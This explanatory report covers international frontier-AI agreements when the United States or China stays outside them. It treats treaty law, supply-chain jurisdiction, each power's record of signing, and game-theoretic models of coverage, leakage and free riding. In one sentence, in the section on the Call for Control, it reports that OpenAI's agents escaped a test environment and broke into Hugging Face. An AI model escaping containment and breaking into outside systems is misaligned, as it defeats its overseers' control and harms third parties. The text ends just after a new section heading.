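# What happens to international agreements on frontier AI when a leading supplier state stays outside them

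## What does it mean for a leading AI supplier to stay outside an agreement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few developers, most in the United States and some in China, make these models. Governments have negotiated several international texts on AI. One is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts the rest as soft law, which has no binding legal force.

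The United States and China have stayed out of several of these texts. In February 2026, for instance, both declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. Each is a leading supplier state, meaning that its companies and territory provide a large share of the world's frontier models, the computing power behind them, or both. A state that has not accepted an agreement, binding or not, is a non-participant in it. How much its absence harms the others depends on which parts of the supply it controls and what kind of text it has refused.

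### From chipmaking machines to downloadable models

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the long industrial chain behind a frontier model, from refined minerals and electricity to the finished model. The upstream inputs are what manufacturers need to make AI chips: lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy; and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. The finished chips go into data centres, and chips and data centres together are called compute. Developers need compute both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (called parameters or weights) using very large amounts of data, and to run it for users.

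Developers supply those users in one of two ways. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can log what customers do, change the model, or cut someone off. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Nobody can recall the copies, so a government that orders the developer to stop will affect only future releases.

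A state controls this supply through its jurisdiction over companies, hardware and exports. It can order a developer with offices in the country to test a model or delay a release, set conditions for data centres on its soil, and require a licence before chips or machines leave. Export controls on AI hardware already extend to chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems of the Dutch firm ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies such equipment and chip factories as the most upstream point at which a government can enforce controls. Compute is well suited to this kind of control because chips are specialised physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a government can deny access to them.

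A supplier gains more power from being able to withhold an input than from charging a high price for it. Akimitsu finds that a more expensive upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input accounts for so little of that cost. Losing the input altogether does more harm. The layers of the AI supply chain also lie in different countries. A state can be home to the leading developers and still depend on other states for the machines that make its chips, so its absence from an agreement does not put the whole chain beyond the participants' control.

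### How a text comes to bind a state

International texts on AI mostly address governments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) makes this point about the recommendations from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and from UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. An agreement of this kind therefore changes a developer's legal duties in two steps: a state accepts an obligation, then applies or passes a law that its companies must obey. If the developer's home state never accepts the obligation, the agreement gives it no reason to apply or pass such a law.

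The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, published by the UK Foreign Office in 1980, sets out the rules for how states join a treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign it. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so, but large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed may be able to join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Finally, the treaty must enter into force, which normally happens once a set number of states have consented to be bound.

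The AI treaty shows how far apart these stages can be. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, consent to be bound by it (Council of Europe, 2024). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union, so the treaty was still not in force two years after it opened for signature.

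Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can still come to bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. It is hard to name a rule specific to frontier AI that has reached that point.

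A state that has signed but not ratified is somewhere in between. Under Article 18, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, applies this duty to the AI treaty's signatories and describes their position as less than full legal commitment but more than a gesture for show. The duty is still weak, because the treaty consists largely of general principles that each party carries out through measures of its own choosing, and only a fairly extreme act would defeat such a broad purpose.

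Political declarations do not go through this process, and governments endorse them without creating legal obligations. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal this, but the title is not decisive. The United Nations Treaty Collection counts the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty. A state that refuses to endorse a political declaration avoids the expectation that it will follow it, and some embarrassment if it later does not, but no legal duty. Non-binding commitments can still have consequences in court. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a company that reports publicly under the G7's voluntary code for AI developers creates a record that a judge may read as evidence of due care.

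### Five ways of staying out

A reluctant state's power over a text depends on the rule for adopting it. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption by default requires the consent of all the states taking part. At an international conference, it requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many diplomatic bodies work by consensus, under which a text passes if no delegation formally objects. A state can stay outside an agreement in five ways, which differ considerably in their effects on everyone else.

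- It can decline to sign. The others keep their text and the absentee owes nothing under it. Coming in later may be harder than it sounds. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in drafting the AI treaty needs an invitation to accede, and every existing party must agree to the invitation.
- It can sign and never ratify. It then owes the limited duty of Article 18, and it may enjoy some of the reputation of a participant for as long as nobody asks about ratification.
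- It can vote against the text. Where a majority decides, this records opposition and stops nothing. Nor does a vote in favour commit anyone: *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer written before the AI treaty existed, warned that even states voting for such a treaty would have no obligation to adopt it.
- It can block the text under a consensus rule. Here the objector denies the agreement to all the others as well, unless they take it to a different forum. The threat alone may be enough to change the wording.
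- It can join and then withdraw. Some treaties set easy terms. A party may leave the AI treaty at any time by notifying the Council of Europe, and its obligations end roughly three months later. Where a treaty is silent, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and then on twelve months' notice.

A state that joins the AI treaty can still obstruct it. Amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them, so one reluctant party could hold up any later attempt to tighten the rules. A state that stayed outside would have no such veto.

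### Participation, conduct and reach

A treaty's list of signatories is weak evidence of how states behave. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith but sometimes fail to. A state that has refused a treaty may follow its rules anyway, because its own law already requires the same things or because its companies want a single procedure for all their markets. The Council of Europe treaty encourages its parties to help outside states act consistently with its terms.

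Coverage is the share of the governed activity that takes place under participants' jurisdiction. Reach is the share of that activity that changes because of the agreement. For example, a hypothetical treaty might require an outside safety test for large training runs. If developers worldwide carry out 100 such runs a year, 30 of them in participating states, coverage is 30 percent. If developers in those states ignore the rule for half of those runs, and nobody elsewhere follows it, reach is 15 percent. If they comply for all 30, and foreign developers test another 40 runs so they can sell to participants, reach is 70 percent, but coverage is still 30 percent.

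Leakage is the share of participants' reductions that is offset by increases among non-participants. If the invented treaty capped training, participants might cancel ten runs while developers elsewhere started four that they would not otherwise have started. Leakage would then be 40 percent, and the world total would fall by six runs.

Dilution is the weakening of a text to win or keep a state's participation, though people can disagree about whether a particular compromise counts as dilution. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, judges that compromises made the AI treaty more robust because they favoured global accessibility and adaptiveness to new technology, but still considers China's absence a problem for its legitimacy. Even wide participation in that treaty would do little to regulate frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty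 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no obligations aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

### One model, three states

Suppose a company in state A trains a model, runs it on rented servers in state B, and sells access to customers in state C. B and C have joined a treaty on frontier AI, but A has not. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, it binds each party across its whole territory (Article 29), so this treaty can impose duties covering whatever happens in B and C.

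| Activity | Place | What the treaty can require |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model, testing it before release, guarding the weights | A | Nothing of A |
| Running the model on servers | B | B must license data centres, make their operators keep records on large customers, and order them to cut off a customer who breaks the rules |
| Sale and use | C | C must demand test results before sale, make sellers tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and prohibit certain uses |
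| The company's own internal use, and sales inside A | A | Nothing of A |

The treaty can still affect what happens in A. If C will not admit the model without test results, the company has a reason to run the tests at home. C's requirement is a market-access condition, which a company must meet before it may sell in a jurisdiction. The legal duty behind it falls on C alone, so A's government has no obligation to help and could even forbid the company to hand over the results.

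B and C would also have limited information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up Cobbe and colleagues' idea of an "accountability horizon", meaning that firms in an AI supply chain see little beyond their own contractual partners. The data-centre operator in B knows its customer and the load on its machines, but probably does not know what data the model was trained on or what the developer found in its own tests. C's regulator relies on what the seller discloses.

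The company can also change this arrangement easily. If it moves its servers from B to A, B's duties no longer apply to anything, while C keeps its power over sales. If it publishes the weights, customers in C can run the model on their own machines. C can still regulate those customers and any local firm that builds on the model, but it can no longer block access by barring a single seller from its market.

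The European Union has so far taken a position much like C's. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, it undertakes to apply the AI treaty to private companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them within the Union. That list does not include training in another country. Even if A joined, this treaty would leave most of what happens there before release unregulated, because the Council of Europe excluded research and development on systems not yet available for use, except where testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

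## Which AI agreements have the United States and China stayed out of, and why?

Nearly every international text on AI since 2023 is a political declaration, so taking part has mostly meant endorsing a text. The United States and China have each endorsed some of these texts, and each has declined one that the other accepted. They did not both stay out of any of the texts below until February 2026.

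| Instrument and date | Legal force | Subject | Participants | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, 2023 | Political declaration | Military AI | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Probably endorsed |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Political declaration | Frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, 2024 | Political declaration | Military AI | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
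| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Political declaration | AI in general | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025–26 | General Assembly decisions creating an advisory body | AI in general | Open to the votes of all 193 UN members | Appears to have opposed the choice of members | Appears to have supported it |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Political declaration | Military AI | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Did not sign | Did not sign |
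| New Delhi summit statement, February 2026 | Political declaration | AI in general | Dozens of countries | Signed | Signed |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Political declaration | Frontier AI | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| Paris Call for AI Safety, November 2026 | Political declaration | Frontier AI | Six countries, with companies and civil society groups | Joined the talks, not a signatory | Not a signatory |

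### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The 2023 declaration from Bletchley Park, in Britain, is the only text on frontier AI in the table that both the United States and China signed. Hirdaramani reported in *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously* that the participants agreed to cooperate on monitoring and reducing the risks of the most advanced models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers, and that all of them had signed.

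Support for the military texts has shrunk. Asia Financial reports that around 60 nations, including the United States and "excluding China", endorsed a modest blueprint at the summits in The Hague and Seoul. That report conflates two texts. It is right about Seoul, but China appears to have endorsed the call to action at The Hague. Sterling reported for Reuters that the American government also brought its own declaration on responsible military AI to The Hague and invited all states to join it.

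The 35 countries that signed in A Coruña accepted 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and stressed risk assessment, testing and training. They also agreed to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each state decide how much to share. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Other delegates pointed to strained relations between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries continue. These remarks help explain why 50 of the countries present did not sign, but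 none of them came from the American or Chinese government.

The United States refused to sign the communique at the Paris AI summit. TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* counts 60 signatories, including China. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 countries; the European Union and the African Union Commission make up the difference. The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. Katz (2025), in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, quotes a more contentious priority, "promoting the coordination of international governance". Britain also refused to sign, and its prime minister's spokesman said the government had been unable to agree to every part of the text.

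A year later, in New Delhi, both powers signed a leaders' statement on AI in general. The American signature was surprising because, shortly before the statement was due on the closing day, the head of the US delegation told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Evidently his government did not regard signing a shared vision as accepting global governance.

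The United Nations' separate efforts include the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but has no authority over states or developers. According to a UN timeline, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The General Assembly appears to have created the panel without a vote in 2025, and the United States appears to have voted against the appointment of its members in early 2026. But the United States has not boycotted UN discussions of AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states.

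### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, just before the annual gathering of leaders at the UN. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository for AI software. The call refers to such incidents and contains three requests (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

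- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators getting enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
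- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

No law backs the word "mandatory" in the first request. The Call creates no UN agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also does not demand slower development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

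The third request is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). An agency on that model would need to check what developers do, and most of the developers worth checking are in the two countries that did not sign. The signatories asked only that UN members explore the idea, so a government could endorse the Call without agreeing to any particular inspection.

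Counts of the signatories vary slightly. The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries, which could reflect a late addition or the two Finnish names. Reports have also differed on France. It is not on the launch list, and The Jakarta Post named it among the absentees, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The Call stayed open to further endorsements, so the launch list shows only who had signed at the start.

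France soon had its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, which came out of talks President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November with governments, researchers and company heads. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with non-sensitive results in a public repository, and better early warning of serious incidents. Governments also said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm. Several leading developers signed too.

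Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists only six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the talks, but their countries are not on that list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, and that the Japanese prime minister thought states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

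### What the American government has said

The United States did not immediately explain why it declined to sign in Paris, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The best evidence of its reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave there before the statement came out. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and objected to foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. But he was mainly criticizing European law, and he did not go through the statement's clauses. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

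In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios put the objection in terms of sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) pairs the rejection of global governance with the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". A country gains sovereignty in this sense by adopting advanced AI on its own terms, which the American government hopes will mean buying American systems.

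In June 2026, officials set out the commercial side of the argument at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He proposed that trusted partners specialise and trade instead of each trying to build every layer of the supply chain at home. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau criticised governance efforts at the UN and at the organisation that China was about to launch, and spoke of dispelling "the myth of AI global governance". He argued that private companies had built the most advanced AI, and that no state-directed rival could keep pace with countries that left those companies free.

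Kratsios gave the fullest statement of the US position at the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call for Control. He said that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, the administration's new name for AI, and that a global regulator would not secure prosperity. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. He said his government was already testing new capabilities with the leading developers, coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarifying which existing laws apply to harmful uses. According to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), he concluded from these steps that there was no reason to pause development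 or constrain it with new global structures. He said that American legislators would write the rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

The day before, President Donald Trump had given the General Assembly a different reason. He said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and intended to stay ahead, and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall. This is an argument against anything that might slow American companies, regardless of who writes the rules.

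The sovereignty argument is a reasonable objection to a UN institution with powers of verification, but it is much weaker against the rest of the Call for Control. Congress could require independent testing, and an American agency could exchange incident reports with foreign counterparts, without giving authority to anyone abroad. The A Coruña principles also leave oversight with each state. So the administration either sees such texts as first steps towards a global regulator, which would fit Kratsios's warning about dialogue, or objects to the duties themselves. Trump's speech makes the second explanation at least plausible.

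### What China has said

China's reasons for declining particular texts are much harder to establish. Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the Call for Control does not explain why either power is absent. Chinese officials have mostly made general statements about where rules should come from.

China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). An opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, adds that Beijing presents AI as a development right, which appeals to many poorer countries, while regulating it tightly at home through algorithm registries and mandatory labels on synthetic content. In November 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity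 and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and "closed, exclusive groupings". She was answering a question about a new American-led supply chain declaration, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), so her answer does not explain why China declined other texts.

A preference for the UN does not explain China's record very well either. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, though none of those was a UN meeting. It has not signed the Call for Control, even though the signatories want UN members to explore a new institution and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call's launch. China may object to verification inside its own laboratories or to a text that others drafted, or it may not want to accept limits that the United States has refused. The public record does not show which of these reasons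 mattered, if any did.

### Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Both governments also lead their own groups. Helberg and representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025. According to the State Department, its purpose is to make members less dependent on suppliers that might exploit that dependence to put pressure on them, and it does not seek to isolate anyone. Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration and had 26 signatories by November 2026, according to an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

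Ten of those participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Besides the United States and Britain, they were Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia, along with three Middle Eastern states: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration calls protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour, according to the State Department text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own policies against undue access to these technologies. They also resolved to set up working groups, and five were proposed, on subjects from supply chains to the security of AI systems. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to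 secure AI supply chains* (2026).

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to The Standard, it had 29 founding members and 37 members by November, mostly from the Global South, with Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam among them. WAICO promotes inclusive governance under the slogan "AI for All". Its legal force is unclear, because being an organisation rather than a declaration does not by itself mean that its members have obligations to one another.

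The Standard gives good reasons to doubt its own comparison of the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance within days of signing in San Francisco. Membership has not kept states from signing frontier AI texts either. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control, and Kazakhstan signed the Call. These countries, at least, could work with a leading supplier state on trade and technology and still endorse an oversight proposal that the supplier had not joined.

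### Do both powers decline only the texts that add duties?

One simple, testable account of this record is that the United States and China accept texts that add no specific expectations about what a government or developer should do, and decline those that add some. The account refers to expectations rather than legal duties because none of the declarations in the table creates a legal duty.

On that reading, the account fits much of the table, with several exceptions. Both powers signed the general statements from Bletchley and New Delhi. Both declined the 20 principles in A Coruña, where some delegates were openly uneasy about concrete policies. Neither signed the two frontier texts of autumn 2026, which call for independent evaluation and incident reporting.

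- The United States declined the Paris statement of 2025, which consisted of broad priorities. China signed it.
- China did not endorse the military text in Seoul, which Asia Financial calls modest. The United States did.
- If the United States did vote against the members of the UN scientific panel, it opposed a body that could impose nothing on anyone.
- The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, though it has not ratified it.
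- The American government wrote practical cooperation on enforcement into the San Francisco Declaration, so it will accept some expectations when it leads the drafting.

For the United States, the change of administration in January 2025 explains at least as much. Under President Joe Biden, it joined all three multilateral declarations in the table and signed the Council of Europe convention. Under Trump, it has declined every declaration in the table except New Delhi's. The United States could therefore have declined to sign at A Coruña because the principles there were more concrete than Seoul's, or because a different government was deciding, and the table is not enough to separate the two explanations.

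China had no such change of leadership, so its choices are easier to compare. It accepted the broad statements from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and declined two successive military texts and the more specific proposals on frontier AI. The account about duties fits these choices with one apparent exception, Seoul, and whether Seoul is an exception depends on how demanding one thinks the blueprint was. But there are few texts to compare, and it is easy to call a text demanding after learning who refused it. A missing name is also not always a refusal. Any leader could endorse the Call for Control, so a missing endorsement from Beijing or Washington is different from either government turning down a draft during negotiations.

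## Why can one absent supplier weaken an agreement among all the others?

The effect of an agreement to limit some activity depends on how much of the activity it covers, how large a cut it requires, and how much of that cut leaks away because outsiders do more:

net reduction = coverage × required cut × (1 − leakage)

The formula assumes that participants comply and that nobody outside the agreement copies their rule. Suppose an agreement requires a 40 percent cut. If the largest supplier stays outside, the agreement might cover 25 percent of the activity and lose half its effect to leakage. If that supplier joins, the agreement might cover 90 percent and lose a tenth of its effect. The middle rows of the table change one of these numbers at a time.

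| Coverage | Required cut | Leakage | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 40% | 10% | 32.4% |

In this example, low coverage weakens the agreement more than leakage does, but low coverage and high leakage tend to occur together. A state that dominates supply usually has the factories, staff and customers to take over what others give up, whereas a small absentee could absorb very little. The participants cannot make up the loss by adopting stricter limits. At 25 percent coverage and 50 percent leakage, even a complete ban among them would lower the world total by only 12.5 percent.

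The formula also measures activity rather than harm. If the work that moves abroad is more dangerous there, harm falls by less than the formula implies and could even rise.

### Why four states join when all ten would gain

The formula takes membership as given. The standard account of who joins comes from the economist Scott Barrett, whose *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Economists call these conditions internal and external stability. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

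Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models the problem with simple arithmetic. States first decide whether to join the agreement. Members then decide whether to restrain themselves based on what maximizes their joint payoff, while each outsider chooses alone.

Suppose there are ten equal states, and each state that restrains itself gives all ten a benefit of 1 but gives up 3.5 itself. A state acting alone would lose 2.5 on balance, so without an agreement no state restrains itself and everyone gets 0. If *k* members restrain themselves, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. An agreement therefore needs at least four members before they are better off than with no agreement.

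An agreement of exactly four is stable:

- If a member leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop. The state that left drops from 0.5 to 0.
- If an outsider joins, it drops from 4 to 1.5, because it now pays for its own restraint and gains only 1 from it.

Agreements of more than four states don't last, because members gain by leaving. A member of a five-state agreement gets 1.5, but if it leaves, the other four carry on and it gets 4. In an agreement of all ten, each state gets 6.5 and could get 9 by leaving. Groups of fewer than four do nothing, and a state loses nothing by joining one, so Barrett assumes that states keep joining until there are four.

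Every state would prefer an agreement among all ten to the agreement among four. Each of the four members would see its gain rise from 0.5 to 6.5, and each of the six outsiders from 4 to 6.5. The total gain would be 65 instead of 26. But each state would rather stay out while the other nine restrain themselves, and no rule stops it from doing so.

States that meet year after year can punish a defector later, but Barrett also requires that the punishers want to carry out the punishment. Suppose one of the ten cheats and then has to make amends by restraining itself for a period while the other nine do not. Each of the nine gets 1 during that period, but would get 6.5 if they forgave the cheat and all ten went back to restraint. They would forgive, and the cheat knows this beforehand. Among four states, each punisher gets 1 from punishing and 0.5 from forgiving, so the threat is credible. Among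 five, forgiving gives each punisher 1.5, so the threat is not credible and the limit is again four.

That limit depends on the cost of restraint. With the same ten states and the same benefit of 1:

| Cost of restraint | States in the stable agreement | Total gain | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

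Agreements among equals have broad membership when they are worth little. If restraint brings only a small net gain, every member is needed to make it worthwhile, so any departure would end the agreement. In one of Barrett's examples, each country's restraint lowers its own payoff by 149 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 1. All 150 countries sign, and each ends up with a net gain of 1.

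A treaty with many members may achieve very little. About 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate and biodiversity. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, noted that these countries might have achieved full cooperation or might only have written down what they would have done anyway.

### When one state counts for more than the other nine

In this example, the states differ. The leading state's restraint is worth 6 to every state, and the restraint of each of the nine others is worth 0.4. If all ten take part, each gets a benefit of 9.6, close to the 10 of the first example. Each of the nine smaller states still gives up 3.5 by taking part.

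Without the leader, the nine produce a benefit of 3.6 for every state, and each of them keeps 0.1 after its costs, compared with 6.1 if the leader joined. If one of the nine leaves, the benefit falls to 3.2 and each of the remaining eight would lose 0.3, so they stop. The state that left would then lose its 0.1, so the agreement is stable by the strict test. But a small rise in costs, or a modest offer from the leader to one of the nine, would end it.

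The example does not yet explain why the leader would stay out. At a cost of 3.5, it would restrain itself even without a treaty, because its own restraint is worth 6 to it. Mancur Olson, an economist who studied collective action, called a group with such a member "privileged". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to great powers, which might set and enforce safety standards for their own benefit and also help everyone else. The paper also warns that great powers acting separately could still push one another into a race.

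Suppose restraint costs the leader 8, perhaps because it has more business to lose. It would now lose 2 by restraining itself alone. If the other nine states restrain themselves anyway, it gets 3.6 outside the agreement and only 1.6 inside, so it stays out, even though its restraint would be worth 60 to the ten states together.

The nine could refuse to do anything unless the leader joins. The leader would then gain 1.6 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it would join. This threat is fairly credible, because each of the nine would lose only 0.1 by carrying it out. The same threat would not keep a small state in the full agreement. If one left, the leader would still gain 1.2 from continuing and the other eight would gain 5.7 each, so they would continue.

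Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than they need to enter into force, which suggests that this minimum number mainly helps states coordinate and does little to stop free riding.

Other things being equal, a large state should be more willing to join than a small one, because it receives more of the benefit of its own restraint. In the model from *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country has a reason to join only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. For example, if three countries had populations of 10, 8 and 3, the two large ones would form an agreement and the small one would stay out, because 18 is more than twice 3. If the largest state stays out, it must lose unusually much from restraint or value it less than the others do.

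### Problems that need everyone and problems that need one state

The formula and the game both describe what Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* calls an aggregate effort, where the result depends on what all states do combined. The book also covers four other kinds of problem, and a large state's absence has different effects in each. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) presents Barrett's account using the examples of asteroids, polio, international time and climate change.

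A **single best effort** good is one that a single capable state can provide for everyone, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. If the only capable state refuses, an agreement among the others achieves nothing, but that state usually has good reason to act without a treaty. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, adds that such goods tend to be undersupplied when several states could provide them, because each would rather another state paid.

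In a **weakest-link** problem, the result depends on whichever country does least. Polio eradication fails if one country doesn't eliminate the disease, so a poor country with few clinics can defeat the effort as thoroughly as a great power can. A worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be the same kind of problem. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) seeks assurance that neither the United States nor China "nor anyone else" is advancing towards it.

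In an agreement based on **mutual restraint**, states agree not to do something, such as test a weapon. Each state's willingness to hold back depends on what its rivals do, so when a large state stays outside, its rivals can abandon restraint, and then their own rivals can do the same. States that do not compete with the absent state may still have good reason to keep their promises to one another. The damage depends on which states fear which others, so the agreement's coverage is a poor guide to it.

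In a **coordination** problem, states need a common way of doing something, such as keeping time. Once enough of them use a standard, others gain by adopting it, so nobody has to force them. A large outsider may follow the standard without signing the agreement. It can also promote a different standard, and if it has enough customers, participants may have to support both or switch.

A single treaty can contain several of these problems. It might set a common format for accident reports and also ban a dangerous experiment. If the leading state stays out, it may well use the format anyway, but one experiment on its territory would defeat the ban.

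Anomaly also thinks Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, but some of Barrett's cases, including a ban on genetic enhancement, assume wide agreement about what is beneficial. An absent state that is free riding wants the result and hopes others will provide it. If the state instead considers the restraint harmful, making compliance less burdensome may not persuade it to join.

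### Business, information and example

Participants can lose in other ways, even if the absent state does nothing new.

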